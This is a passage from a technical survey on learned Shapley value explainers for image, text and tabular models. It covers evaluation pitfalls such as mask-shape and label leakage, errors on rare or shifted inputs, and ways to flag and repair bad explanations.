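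A separate evaluator can still share errors with the surrogate, because both learn from the same images with similar methods. It can also be unreliable on many of the test inputs. FastSHAP's evaluator trained on subsets drawn with equal probability, and nearly all subsets of 196 squares contain about half of them. If the evaluator masked the same 196 squares that the explanations score, it practically never trained on an image with less than a quarter or more than three quarters visible. The inclusion and exclusion curves run from 0 to 100%, so half of each curve would depend on the evaluator's extrapolation. ViT Shapley's surrogate doesn't have this gap, because its training drew the number of visible patches uniformly.

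### Information in the shape of a mask

ViT Shapley did worse than several other methods when Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on images without the top-ranked patches, as ROAR prescribes. Accuracy fell faster with those methods' rankings, probably because the retrained classifier could use the positions of the missing patches. If an explainer ranks all the patches of a church highest and the test blanks them, the hole is shaped like a church, and a classifier trained on such images can learn to recognize it. An explanation that outlines objects well may therefore score worse in this test than one that outlines them badly.

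Covert and colleagues checked this by retraining without positional embeddings, the vectors that give a transformer the location of each patch. Without them, the classifier can't detect the shape of the hole left by the removed patches. Removing the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest then reduced accuracy fastest, but only when few patches were removed. Because this classifier also differs from the one being explained, the result is better evidence for the leakage explanation than for a general advantage of ViT Shapley. When they instead retrained on only the top-ranked patches, ViT Shapley did best with and without positional embeddings.

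A mask can carry far more information than an outline if a network learns to use it as a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* demonstrates this with methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train a selector and a predictor together. The selector chooses a few features from the whole input, and the predictor receives only those. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, L2X classified 96.0% of test images correctly from a single pixel each. No single pixel of a handwritten 7 identifies it as a 7, so the selector had recognized the digit and chosen a pixel position that the predictor had learned to associate with it. The 784 possible positions were more than enough to encode ten digits.

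Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best jointly trained selector chooses at most one feature. The selector can also leave out a feature that decides which of the others matter. For example, when one variable switches between two formulas, the selector can choose the variables from the right formula, and the predictor can infer the switch variable's value from that choice.

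They measured the effect by running the selections through EVAL-X, which had no opportunity to learn the code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The paper that introduced EVAL-X also introduced REAL-X, which trains its predictor separately on random masks so that the explainer cannot learn to signal the label through its choice of pixels. REAL-X's good result on MNIST is partly due to its predictor and EVAL-X learning from masks drawn in the same way. EVAL-X trained on images with about half the pixels visible, so its accuracy on one visible pixel is an extrapolation, although nobody would expect one pixel to be enough to identify a digit.

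Better evidence for REAL-X comes from two radiologists, who ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the averages for the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

### Can a Shapley explainer leak the answer?

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley don't train the explainer in the way that produced the codes. Their surrogate finishes training before the explainer starts, and it trains only on random masks. The explainer's scores never determine which patches the surrogate receives, and no other network learns to interpret those scores. Encoding a message in the scores would only move them away from the Shapley values and raise the loss.

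*Have We Learned to Explain?* warns about amortized explainers that output the coefficients of a linear model trained to predict the label. Such a network could recognize the label and encode it in the coefficients in any way that gives the right prediction. FastSHAP also outputs the coefficients of an additive model, but it has to fit the fixed surrogate on many random subsets of each input, which leaves little freedom to do this.

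Another leak comes from choosing which class to explain, and it affects even exact Shapley values. Suppose a classifier gives "church" a probability of 0.5 when nothing is visible. Patch A adds 0.3 and patch B subtracts 0.2, so the whole image gets 0.6. Patch A has the highest Shapley value for "church", and the probability of "church" is 0.8 when only A is visible. Patch B has the highest Shapley value for "not church", and the probability of "not church" is 0.7 when only B is visible, compared with 0.4 for the whole image. Each class therefore gets a higher probability from its top patch alone than from the whole image.

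Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. They prove that when an explanation targets the true label, its top features can predict that label better on average than all the features together. In their example, a hospital note contains "denies chest pain". An explanation of the readmission risk could leave out "denies", and a 55% risk might then look like 80%. If an explanation doesn't depend on the label, its top features can't predict the label better on average than the full input. Explaining the predicted class meets this condition, but that class can still look too likely on particular inputs.

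They tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When explaining the true label, many methods selected parts of the input that predicted the label better than the whole input did. Errors in the evaluator, the model that predicts labels from partial inputs, could produce the same pattern, so they compared the excess with that of methods that can't leak the label on average. Those methods exceeded the full-input result only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the excess in the others.

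As an alternative, they propose FastSHAP-KL, which uses the same training loss with a different value function:

$$v(S)=-\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate, and the value is highest when the visible features reproduce its full set of class probabilities. The explainer then outputs one score per feature instead of one per class, and a feature that counts against the predicted class can rank highly. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the true label (higher is better) as more features become visible, when the original FastSHAP explains the predicted class.

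| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| KernelSHAP on the surrogate | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |

FastSHAP-KL was clearly better than FastSHAP on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. The retinal scores are poor in absolute terms. If the model predicted the usual five grades of disease, guessing uniformly would score −1.61, which is better than the model scored with FastSHAP's top features. Jethani and colleagues still consider class-specific scores useful when the question concerns the same class for every input, such as which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop a bacterium from growing.

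This kind of leakage also helps class-specific methods in the image tests. Covert and colleagues explained the true class and measured its probability. Attention maps can't benefit because they are the same for every class.

### Does a better score mean more accurate values?

Covert and colleagues also ran the same tests on converged KernelSHAP values for 100 ImageNette images. For the true class, KernelSHAP scored 0.589 on deletion, against 0.691 for the explainer. For the other classes, it scored 0.158 on insertion, against 0.093. The explainer achieved about 72% of KernelSHAP's improvement over a random order on deletion and 58% on insertion. The explainer's figures are identical to those from the 1,000-image tests, so the two methods may not have explained the same images.

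More accurate Shapley values gave better rankings here, but this doesn't hold in general, because no single ranking is best at every number of features. In an example adapted from *Don't be fooled*, feature 3 alone gives a prediction of 0.9, features 1 and 2 together give 1, and either of them alone gives 0. Adding feature 1 or 2 to feature 3 leaves the prediction at 0.9, and all three together give 1. The exact Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Deleting feature 3 first, then 1, then 2, gives predictions of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. The order 1, 3, 2, which contradicts the Shapley values, gives 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, which average 0.475. Lower averages are better in this test, so the wrong order scores better, because features 1 and 2 can replace feature 3 until one of them is deleted.

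A lead on deletion is therefore evidence that an explainer finds patches whose removal quickly changes the masked model's prediction. That may be enough for someone who wants to know where in an X-ray to look. It isn't evidence that a patch with a score of 0.05 contributed 0.05, or that one patch mattered twice as much as another. Doubling every score on half of the images wouldn't change the results of any of the tests above.

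## Why do the predictions fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Jethani and colleagues proved that an ideal explainer outputs exact Shapley values. Their proof assumes enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimization, and it covers only the training distribution and the value function used in training. Explainers go wrong when one of these conditions fails. The table shows where each kind of error appears, except the error from biased labels.

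| Cause | Training inputs | New inputs from the same source | Inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training inputs | Small error | Large | Large |
| Network too simple or poorly trained | Large | Large | Large |
| Rare inputs with unusual values | Large on those inputs | Large on those inputs | Depends on how common they are |
| Distribution shift | Small | Small | Can be large |
| Explained model replaced after training | Can be large | Can be large | Can be large |

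### Too few training inputs

Small training sets are a likely cause of the poor results described earlier for SimSHAP on the five-class flower dataset and for FastSHAP on several tables with fewer than 8,000 rows. Photographs seem easier, since FastSHAP still did well in the inclusion and exclusion tests when trained on a quarter of the ImageNette training images (about 2,400), and even on a tenth (about 950).

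Those tests don't measure the size of the scores, which may have worsened more than the ranking. The explainer also started from a network trained on all of ImageNet, so even the version trained on 950 images began with visual features learned from over a million photographs, probably including many left out of its own training set. Those features would be less useful for an explainer trained on 950 medical scans.

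Covert and colleagues compared the explainer with KernelSHAP at equal computation, which is a better test of accuracy. The explainer was more accurate for every training set size on the images it had trained on, but only for most sizes on unseen images. The exceptions were presumably the smallest training sets.

Some gap in accuracy between training images and unseen images is expected. The explainer has trained on a noisy label for each training image, so it can combine that label with what it learned from similar images. For an unseen image, it can use only what it learned from similar images.

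The same pattern appeared in predictions of the value of CIFAR-10 training examples. With 1,000 examples, the explainer had a lower squared error than the noisy labels, but it needed at least 5,000, a tenth of the dataset, before it also correlated better with the converged values. The paper describes the gap between training examples and unseen ones as small. The unseen examples came from the same collection, so this is evidence about generalization but not about distribution shift.

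### What the network can't represent

A made-up model with two features helps to separate the remaining causes:

$$f(x)=|x_1|+x_2$$

Suppose the model is $f(x)=|x_1|+x_2$ and missing features are set to 0. The features don't interact, so their Shapley values are $|x_1|$ and $x_2$. Suppose also that $x_1$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2 in the training data, and that we fit a linear explainer to the exact values by squared error. The best straight-line fit to $|x_1|$ is flat at 1, its average. The explainer therefore always gives feature 1 a score of 1, although the true value is 2 when $x_1=2$ and 0 when $x_1=0$. More data doesn't help, but a network with two hidden ReLU units can represent $|x_1|$ exactly, because $|x_1|=\max(x_1,0)+\max(-x_1,0)$.

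Real explainers are much larger than this, so they probably fail less often from lack of capacity than from poor training. Jumps are harder to represent. A boosted-tree model's output can jump when, say, income crosses a threshold, and under baseline or marginal removal the Shapley value of income then jumps too. A neural network's output can change steeply but not instantly, so the explainer will be wrong for some incomes close to the threshold.

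With a surrogate network, whose outputs are smooth, the mismatch with the trees becomes an error of the surrogate instead of the explainer.

### Rare large values

Training with squared error pushes the explainer to predict the average Shapley value for inputs it can't distinguish. Suppose it can't distinguish 100 transactions. One has a Shapley value of 0.5 for some feature, and the other 99 have a value of 0. Predicting the average, 0.005, for all of them gives the lowest squared error. The explainer then misses nearly all of the one large value, although its mean squared error is only about 0.0025.

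Squared-error training shrinks a rare large value only if the network hasn't learned what makes that input unusual. If the network can recognize the unusual inputs, it fits the large values at the expense of the small ones, as happened with Banzhaf values.

Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023) introduce SASANet in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*. SASANet is a network that predicts by adding up its own feature scores, and it learns to make those scores Shapley values. They trained it on 227,845 credit card transactions, 380 of them fraudulent, and then used KernelSHAP and FastSHAP to explain it. For each test transaction, they gave SASANet only the five features ranked highest by one method at a time. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every fraud gets a higher predicted risk than every legitimate transaction, and about 0.002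 on this data if the predictions are random.

| Features given to SASANet | Average precision on fraud data |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.812 |
| Top 5 by SASANet's own scores | 0.812 |
| Top 5 by KernelSHAP | 0.802 |
| Top 5 by FastSHAP | 0.077 |

FastSHAP mostly failed to find the features that identify a fraud. An explainer that learned typical scores for legitimate transactions and gave similar ones to frauds would fail this way while adding little to its average squared error. But poor training could also explain the result, and the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method. FastSHAP also did worse than KernelSHAP on their census data, where about 6% of the people belong to the rarer class.

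### Outside the training distribution

Suppose again that $f(x)=|x_1|+x_2$, but that $x_1$ is positive in every training input. An explainer that outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a FastSHAP loss of exactly zero, and so does one that outputs $|x_1|$ and $x_2$. Held-out inputs from the same source can't distinguish the two either. A network that has learned a straight line for positive values will probably continue that line below zero, where the correct value is $|x_1|$.

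For the input $x_1=-2$, $x_2=3$, the Shapley values are 2 and 3, but the explainer outputs −2 and 3. These scores add up to 1 instead of 5, so normalization adds 2 to each and returns 0 and 5. The error is now harder to see because the total is correct, but feature 1 gets no credit for the 2 it contributed, and feature 2's score, which was correct before, is 2 too high. When $x_1=-2$, the normalized scores are 0 and $x_2+2$ for any $x_2$.

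The squared error falls from 16 to 8, as it must under normalization. With ten features instead of two, normalization would add only 0.4 to each score. Feature 1 would then score −1.6, the other nine would each be 0.4 too high, and the squared error would fall only to 14.4.

How much worse the average error can get depends on how the mix of inputs changes. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for how common an input is in training and in use, and $e(x)$ for the explainer's squared error on it. Then

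$$\mathbb E_q[e(x)]=\mathbb E_p\Big[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x)\Big]\le C\;\mathbb E_p[e(x)]$$

where $C$ is the largest value of the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Suppose that people over 80 make up 1% of the patients in the training data and 20% of the patients at a new hospital, and that patients of the same age are otherwise alike in both places. $C$ is then 20, so the average error can rise by at most a factor of 20. If the training data contain nobody over 80, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit. The input $x_1=-2$ is in that position.

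### When the surrogate fails too

So far the value function has been correct and only the explainer has been wrong, so running the model on the four feature subsets would give the correct Shapley values. If a surrogate supplies the value function, it may also be wrong, and sampling could then repeat the mistake.

Suppose that the training data again contain only positive values of $x_1$, with an average of 1, and that $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and averages 0. A well-trained surrogate outputs $x_1+x_2$ when both features are visible, $x_1$ when only feature 1 is, $1+x_2$ when only feature 2 is, and 1 when neither is. The table shows what happens for the input $(-2, 3)$ if the surrogate keeps following these formulas when $x_1$ is negative.

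| Value function | none | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Exact conditional expectation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Explained model, baseline 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

(Strictly, the data do not determine a conditional expectation for $x_1=-2$, which never occurs in them. The second row assumes that the features would still be independent there.)

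An explainer trained on this surrogate learns the scores $x_1-1$ and $x_2$, so it outputs −3 and 3. KernelSHAP run to convergence on the surrogate gives the same scores, so comparing the explainer with this reference would show no error. Normalization wouldn't change the scores, since they already add up to the surrogate's total change of 0.

Estimating the Shapley values by sampling the explained model's outputs with a fixed baseline avoids the surrogate's error and gives 2 and 3. These values still depend on the baseline, and some of the inputs that combine original features with baseline values may be unlike anything the explained model trained on. But the outputs on those inputs come from the explained model itself, so the Shapley values describe it correctly even where its predictions are poor.

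ViT Shapley's image surrogate may fail less badly than this one because it starts as a copy of the classifier, which probably keeps the two close on whole images of a new kind. But training only makes the surrogate match the classifier on the training images, and heavily masked unfamiliar images are even further than whole ones from anything it has processed.

### A direct test of shift

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of shifting the inputs, using census, particle-collision and credit card data. SASANet can make a prediction from any subset of features, so they used its own partial predictions as the value function. For 1,000 test rows from each dataset, they computed reference Shapley values from 10,000 random feature orders. They then added a large random offset to every column, on the same scale as the normalized values, and measured each method's root-mean-square error again. FastSHAP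 has no result for the collision data because training on its 10 million rows took too long.

| Method | Error on ordinary rows | Error on shifted rows |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (three datasets) | 0.348, 0.402, 0.514 | 0.348, 0.405, 0.494 |
| FastSHAP (two datasets) | 0.332, 0.473 | 0.522, 0.550 |
| SASANet (three datasets) | 0.113 or less | 0.113 or less |

KernelSHAP's error hardly changed, as expected, since it starts from scratch on every row. FastSHAP's squared error became about 2.5 times as large on one dataset and a third larger on the other.

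The differences between methods are harder to interpret, because KernelSHAP already had large errors on ordinary rows. The reference values come from SASANet's partial predictions, which estimate a conditional expectation. KernelSHAP usually fills in missing features from a fixed baseline or from other rows. If it did so here, part of its error comes from using a different removal rule, and more samples wouldn't reduce that part. Sun and colleagues don't state which rule they used for KernelSHAP or FastSHAP.

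One of their examples suggests that the rules did differ. For a single particle collision, KernelSHAP gave two related measurements scores of −6.26 and 6.14, while the largest SASANet score was 0.7. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to KernelSHAP ignoring the dependence between features. When features are correlated, marginal removal can produce large scores that cancel, as in the earlier example where two identical features got 2 and −1. SASANet avoids this mismatch because its scores and the reference use the same value function.

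The rise in FastSHAP's error is therefore better evidence about shift than the gap between its error and SASANet's. But this FastSHAP explainer was already weak before the shift, as the fraud results show. A random offset in every column is also unlike most changes in real data. For example, a bank's customers might get older while their other details stay much the same. Sun and colleagues accept that SASANet's scores can also get worse under a shift, since SASANet learned them from the training data.

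When Yang and colleagues moved their explainer from Yelp reviews to SST-2, a real change of data, its rank correlation fell by about 0.1. Together, the two experiments cover two tabular datasets with an artificial shift and one pair of text collections about the same subject. They provide little evidence of how well an image explainer would work on scans from a different hospital.

### When the explained model changes

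An explainer learns the Shapley values of one model. Suppose it trains on the model $x_1+x_2$, with both positive and negative inputs, and someone later replaces the model with $|x_1|+x_2$. For $x_1=-2$ the explainer still outputs −2, but the correct value is now 2. The error is the same as before, although this time the input is familiar.

Small changes to a model do less harm. The bound for two similar inputs also applies to two similar models. If their value functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every subset, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Under conditional removal, this holds if the models' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on real inputs, because each value of the value function is an average of those outputs, and averaging can't enlarge the difference. Under marginal or baseline removal, the outputs must also be this close on the spliced inputs,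 which an accuracy test on real data doesn't check.

Frye and colleagues' two census networks agreed on nearly all the data but had very different marginal Shapley values for sex. An explainer trained on the first network's marginal values would still give credit to sex when applied to the second network. If normalization used the second network's output, the scores would still add up to the right total.

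## Can a user detect and repair a bad prediction?

Normalization makes even wrong scores add up to the correct total, so a user has to look for warning signs in the raw scores, before normalization. The signal that takes the least computation is the efficiency gap $g$, the true change in the output minus the sum of the raw scores. It requires two model evaluations, one on the whole input and one with every feature hidden.

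### What the efficiency gap can reveal

If the predicted scores for $d$ features miss the correct total by $g$, normalization removes exactly $g^2/d$ of their squared error. The raw scores must be wrong by at least that much, but the gap $g$ doesn't determine how much error is left after normalization. A large gap suggests that some error remains, because an explainer that is badly wrong about the total is probably also wrong about how to divide it. A gap of zero doesn't show that the scores are right, since wrong scores can also add up to the correct total.

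The meaning of the gap also depends on how the explainer was trained. If training included normalization, adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the loss, so their total can be anything. For example, raw scores of 10.4, 10.3 and 10 for the spam message have a gap of −30 but normalize to the exact Shapley values. If training used FastSHAP's loss without normalization, even a perfectly trained explainer has a gap, which is 0.24 for the spam message. The gap is easiest to interpret for explainers trained by regression on permutation-sampling labels. Every such label satisfies efficiency, so a perfectly trained explainer would too. For the other kinds, it makes more sense to compare the gap with its usual size on held-out inputs than with zero.

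When a surrogate supplies the value function, a user can also compare its output with the explained model's on the whole input, which takes one more evaluation. For the input $(-2, 3)$ in the previous section, the surrogate's output was 1 and the model's was 5. No amount of sampling from the surrogate would reveal this error. Agreement on the whole input, however, doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate on partial inputs.

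### Estimating the error of each prediction

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built a more elaborate warning system in *Selective Explanations*, together with a way to repair the predictions it flags. It has four steps:

1. Train an explainer on noisy labels. Theirs averaged 12 random feature orders each.
2. Fit an error signal, a function that gives each input a number that should be higher when the explainer's prediction is worse.
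3. Choose the coverage, the share of inputs that will keep the explainer's prediction unchanged. For a coverage of 80%, compute the error signal on a separate calibration set and set the threshold so that 80% of those inputs fall below it.
4. For each new input above the threshold, run a sampler briefly and average its estimate with the prediction, using weights fitted in advance.

Two error signals have been tried. The first is disagreement among 20 explainers trained with different random seeds. All 20 run on the input, and the variance of their scores is averaged over the features. The second is a small network that learns to predict the squared distance between the explainer's output and the noisy label. It needs only one explainer and adds almost no computation per explanation.

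Disagreement between explainers can't reveal an error they all share, and the retrained text explainers on MNLI shared most of their error. The learned error predictor's estimate includes noise in the labels as well as the explainer's error. The predictor is also trained on the explainer's own training inputs, where an explainer that has partly memorized its labels will look more accurate than it is. On an input unlike the training data, the predictor may fail for the same reasons as the explainer.

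The tests covered the census and news tables, Yelp reviews, and Toxigen, a set of texts that a classifier labels as toxic or not. Each dataset had 4,000 inputs, half of them for training. The reference values came from converged KernelSHAP for the tables and from KernelSHAP with about 8,000 evaluations for the texts. The next table shows the explainer's mean squared error at 50% coverage. The paper gives the middle column as an upper limit, so the last column is a lower limit, since it is calculated from the other two.

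| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the lowest error signal | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The flagged half had about eight times the error of the other half on the census and Toxigen data, but only about 1.6 times on the news data. On the two text datasets, sorting inputs by the learned signal worked almost as well as sorting them by their true error.

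On the news and Toxigen data, however, the inputs with the smallest squared error did not have the highest rank correlation, so a user who cares about the order of the features could check the wrong inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that one can train the learned signal to predict rank correlation instead.

### The best weight for a prediction

Once an input is flagged, averaging the prediction with the result of a short sampling run can give a more accurate estimate than either alone, because their errors are largely independent. Replacing the prediction with the short run's result alone may make the estimate less accurate.

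Let $B$ be the squared error of the prediction and $V$ the variance of an unbiased sampled estimate, both summed over the features. Give the prediction the weight $\lambda$ and the sampled estimate the weight $1-\lambda$. The sampling errors average to zero, so the cross term vanishes and the expected squared error of the mix is

$$\lambda^2B+(1-\lambda)^2V$$

Setting the derivative $2\lambda B-2(1-\lambda)V$ to zero gives

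$$\lambda=\frac{V}{B+V},\qquad\text{with expected error}\qquad\frac{BV}{B+V}$$

For $B=0.04$ and $V=0.12$, the best weight on the prediction is 0.75, which gives an error of 0.03. The mix is more accurate than the prediction alone, even though the sampled estimate alone has three times the prediction's error.

The formula has a simple interpretation. If one random order has variance $V_1$, then $m$ orders have variance $V_1/m$, and the error of the best mix is

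$$\frac{V_1}{m+V_1/B}$$

So the prediction counts as $V_1/B$ extra orders, the same equivalence that accuracy studies report. ViT Shapley's predictions were on average as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 evaluations, so mixing in a default run of 2,440 evaluations would reduce the squared error of a typical prediction by only about 2%. Sampling is worthwhile on inputs where the prediction is much worse than usual, so the mix needs a good error signal.

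In practice nobody knows $B$ and $V$ for a particular input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues group the calibration inputs by their error signal and fit one weight per group. They run the sampler twice on each input, giving $\tilde\phi$ and $\tilde\phi'$, and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the mix of $\hat\phi$ and $\tilde\phi$ closest to $\tilde\phi'$:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum\,(\tilde\phi-\tilde\phi')\cdot(\tilde\phi-\hat\phi)}{\sum\,\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2}$$

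If the two runs are independent and unbiased, the terms in the numerator average to $V$ and those in the denominator to $B+V$, so the fitted weight approaches the ideal one. The second run must be unbiased but can be noisy, for the same reason that an explainer can learn from noisy labels.

### Results on the worst-explained inputs

Mixing predictions with sampled estimates gave a lower squared error than sampling alone on all four datasets. It also improved the explanations on the news and Toxigen data, where replacing the flagged predictions with sampled estimates made them worse. The poor result of replacement on the news data is unsurprising, because the sampler there was KernelSHAP with 32 subsets, and with 58 features the regression needs at least 57 to have a unique solution.

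Monteiro Paes and colleagues used three random orders for the worst explanations on the tables and twelve on the texts. Mixing for only 20% of the inputs lowered the squared error and raised the rank correlation of the worst explanations on every dataset. On Yelp, the worst 4% of explanations after mixing had a higher rank correlation than the worst 10% before it, and the improvement was clearer on the census data. In the pizza review where the explainer had missed "not amazing", the repaired explanation highlighted the phrase, and its squared error fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

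Mixing for 20% of the Yelp texts also raised the overall rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3. If these are averages over all the texts, the correlation for that 20% must have risen by more than 0.5 on average. The gain was this large partly because the explainer was weak to begin with, and a better one would leave less to repair. Yang and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.61 on Yelp, measured against a different reference, with ten times as many training texts and more accurate labels.

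Repair adds little computation on average because most inputs skip it. Evaluating 12 token orders for a 200-token review takes about 2,400 model evaluations, so repairing a fifth of the reviews adds an average of about 480 evaluations across all reviews. On Toxigen, the selective method with about 1,000 evaluations was more accurate than 50 random orders with about 6,000. The tests did not include image classifiers.

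### Why subtracting the prediction doesn't help

A user could try to remove the prediction's bias by subtracting the predicted scores from the value function, estimating the Shapley values of the remainder, and adding the prediction back. If the prediction is good, the remainder is small and should be easier to estimate.

With permutation sampling, subtracting the prediction and adding it back afterwards doesn't change the estimate. The prediction is additive, so feature $i$ adds exactly $\hat\phi_i$ to it in every order. For example, if the prediction for the spam message is (0.35, 0.35, 0) and the words add 0.2, 0.5 and 0 in the order 1, 2, 3, subtracting the prediction leaves −0.15, 0.15 and 0, and adding it back returns 0.2, 0.5 and 0. The noise comes from interactions between features, and an additive function has no interactions, so subtracting it doesn't reduce the noise.

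Subtracting the prediction from the sampled values and adding it back after the fit also leaves KernelSHAP's estimate unchanged. KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the values, and the prediction is itself additive, so subtracting it first subtracts the predicted scores from the fitted ones. The exception is when there are too few subsets for the regression to have a unique solution. Software then usually returns the smallest scores that fit the values, but subtracting the prediction first gives the scores that fit and are closest to the prediction.

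Subtraction does help samplers whose noise depends on the size of $v(S)$. For the single-subset labels that SimSHAP uses, subtracting the exact Shapley values of the spam message reduces the variance from 0.50 to 0.16. With permutation sampling or a full regression, a prediction can reduce the error only if the user trusts it to some extent, as in the weighted mix.

### Adding a few random orders

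Yang and colleagues had already tried a simpler mix, called local adaption, for their text explainer. It starts from the predicted scores, adds the contributions from $m$ random orders, and divides by $m$. They argue that sampling can find some important tokens, such as rare words, that the explainer will miss. The table shows the rank correlation with the 25-order references. The explainer alone scored 0.42 on MNLI and 0.61 on Yelp.

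| Random orders | MNLI, sampling only | MNLI, with prediction | Yelp, sampling only | Yelp, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Adding the prediction helped in every case, but the gain shrank as the number of orders grew.

Dividing by $m$ looks like a mistake, because the sum has $m+1$ terms. If the prediction is (0.45, 0.25, 0) and the two orders give (0.2, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0), dividing by two gives scores that add up to 1.05 instead of 0.7. Dividing by three gives (0.42, 0.28, 0), which has the right total. The ranking is the same either way, so the correlations in the table don't depend on the divisor.

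This method gives the prediction the same weight as one random order, but on Yelp the explainer was about as accurate as three orders. By the formula for the best mix, two orders plus the prediction should then be about as accurate as five orders, which had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the method scored 0.64. A heavier weight on the prediction would probably have done better, although the formula is for squared error and rank correlation may not follow it.

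A few random orders also give a check that doesn't depend on the training data. The spread between the orders shows how noisy their average is, and a prediction much further from the average than that noise can explain must be wrong. In the $|x_1|$ example, the normalized prediction for the input $(-2, 3)$ is 0 and 5. Running the model with only feature 1 visible completes one order and gives the correct scores, 2 and 3. The check can miss errors that are small compared with the noise.

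In the same example, mixing with a weight of 0.75, fitted on inputs like the training data, would change the correct sampled scores to an incorrect 0.5 and 4.5. Fitted weights are reliable only for inputs that resemble the calibration set. When the sampled estimate clearly contradicts the prediction, it is safer to drop the prediction and keep sampling.

### Intervals with a guarantee

A user might prefer a range for each score over a yes-or-no warning. Conformal prediction can put such ranges around the output of any model. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models trained to imitate SHAP scores.

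The procedure needs a calibration set of inputs with reference scores. For each feature, it sorts the absolute errors of the predictions on these inputs from smallest to largest. With $n$ calibration inputs and a target of 95%, the half-width of the interval is the error at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up to a whole number. With 999 inputs, that is the 950th smallest error. If this error is 0.03 and the prediction for a new input is 0.45, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.48. The guarantee holds because, if the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its error is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 positions among the others.

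The 95% coverage guarantee applies to each feature separately, so with 196 patches, about ten of the true scores will fall outside their intervals in an average image. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so the misses can all fall on the same kind of input. Frauds made up 0.17% of the training transactions in the previous section's credit card data, so the intervals could be wrong for every fraud and still have 95% coverage. The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because the calibration errors no longer represent the errors on new inputs.

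Alkhatib and colleagues reduce the second problem by dividing each error by an estimate of how difficult the input is, which gives wider intervals to harder inputs. Their estimates included the distance to the nearest training examples, the distance to the average example of each class, and the classifier's confidence. The disagreement between retrained explainers could also be used as an estimate. Alkhatib and colleagues tested the method on 30 tabular datasets with boosted-tree models. A small network without a difficulty estimate was significantly faster than TreeSHAP, the fast exact method for trees, but the versions that searched for nearest neighbours were significantly slower.

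Reference scores take almost no compute for tree models, but a single reference for a vision transformer takes at least 300,000 evaluations. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration inputs, and 100 would be a more sensible minimum. References for 100 inputs would take at least 30 million evaluations, about as many as ViT Shapley used for training. Users could calibrate against noisy sampled estimates instead, but the intervals would then include the sampling noise and usually be too wide.

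In *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) used the same framework to estimate the fidelity of approximations such as FastSHAP's. They tested it on 20 tables, again with boosted trees.

Interval FastSHAP produces similar-looking intervals, but a wide one means that the models in an ensemble disagree about a feature, not that the explainer is unsure. *Learning Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance* (Napolitano, Vaiani and Cagliero, 2023) introduced the method for explaining ensembles, such as a random forest of 100 trees. The trees' disagreement about each prediction gives the ensemble's output a range. Two FastSHAP explainers, trained in parallel, then predict a lower and an upper Shapley value for each feature.

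On the census data, the predicted intervals were 0.0050 wide on average, close to the correct 0.0037. But the absolute errors of the interval midpoints added up to 0.078 per explanation, or about 0.0065 per feature if there were 12 features. That average error is larger than the whole interval, so a user who took the interval as a margin of error would be badly misled. *Efficient Neural Network-based Estimation of Interval Shapley Values* (Napolitano, Vaiani and Cagliero, 2024) compares three newer networks for the same task on ten datasets.

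### Provable bounds

*Verified SHAP* offers the strongest check, a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to contain the exact Shapley value for one input. It uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification that takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. The method treats a group of feature subsets as one range of inputs, so it can bound the output for all of them in one pass.

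Here is how this works for word 1 of the spam message. Over all subsets of the other words, word 1 adds between 0.2 and 0.6, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. Now split the subsets into those with word 2 and those without it. Without word 2, word 1 always adds 0.2, and with word 2 it always adds 0.6. Each group has half of the total weight in Shapley's formula, so the value is exactly 0.4. The method would reject a prediction of 0.65 before the split and one of 0.45 after it. (This assumes perfectly tight bounds. Real ones are looser, particularly before the first splits.)

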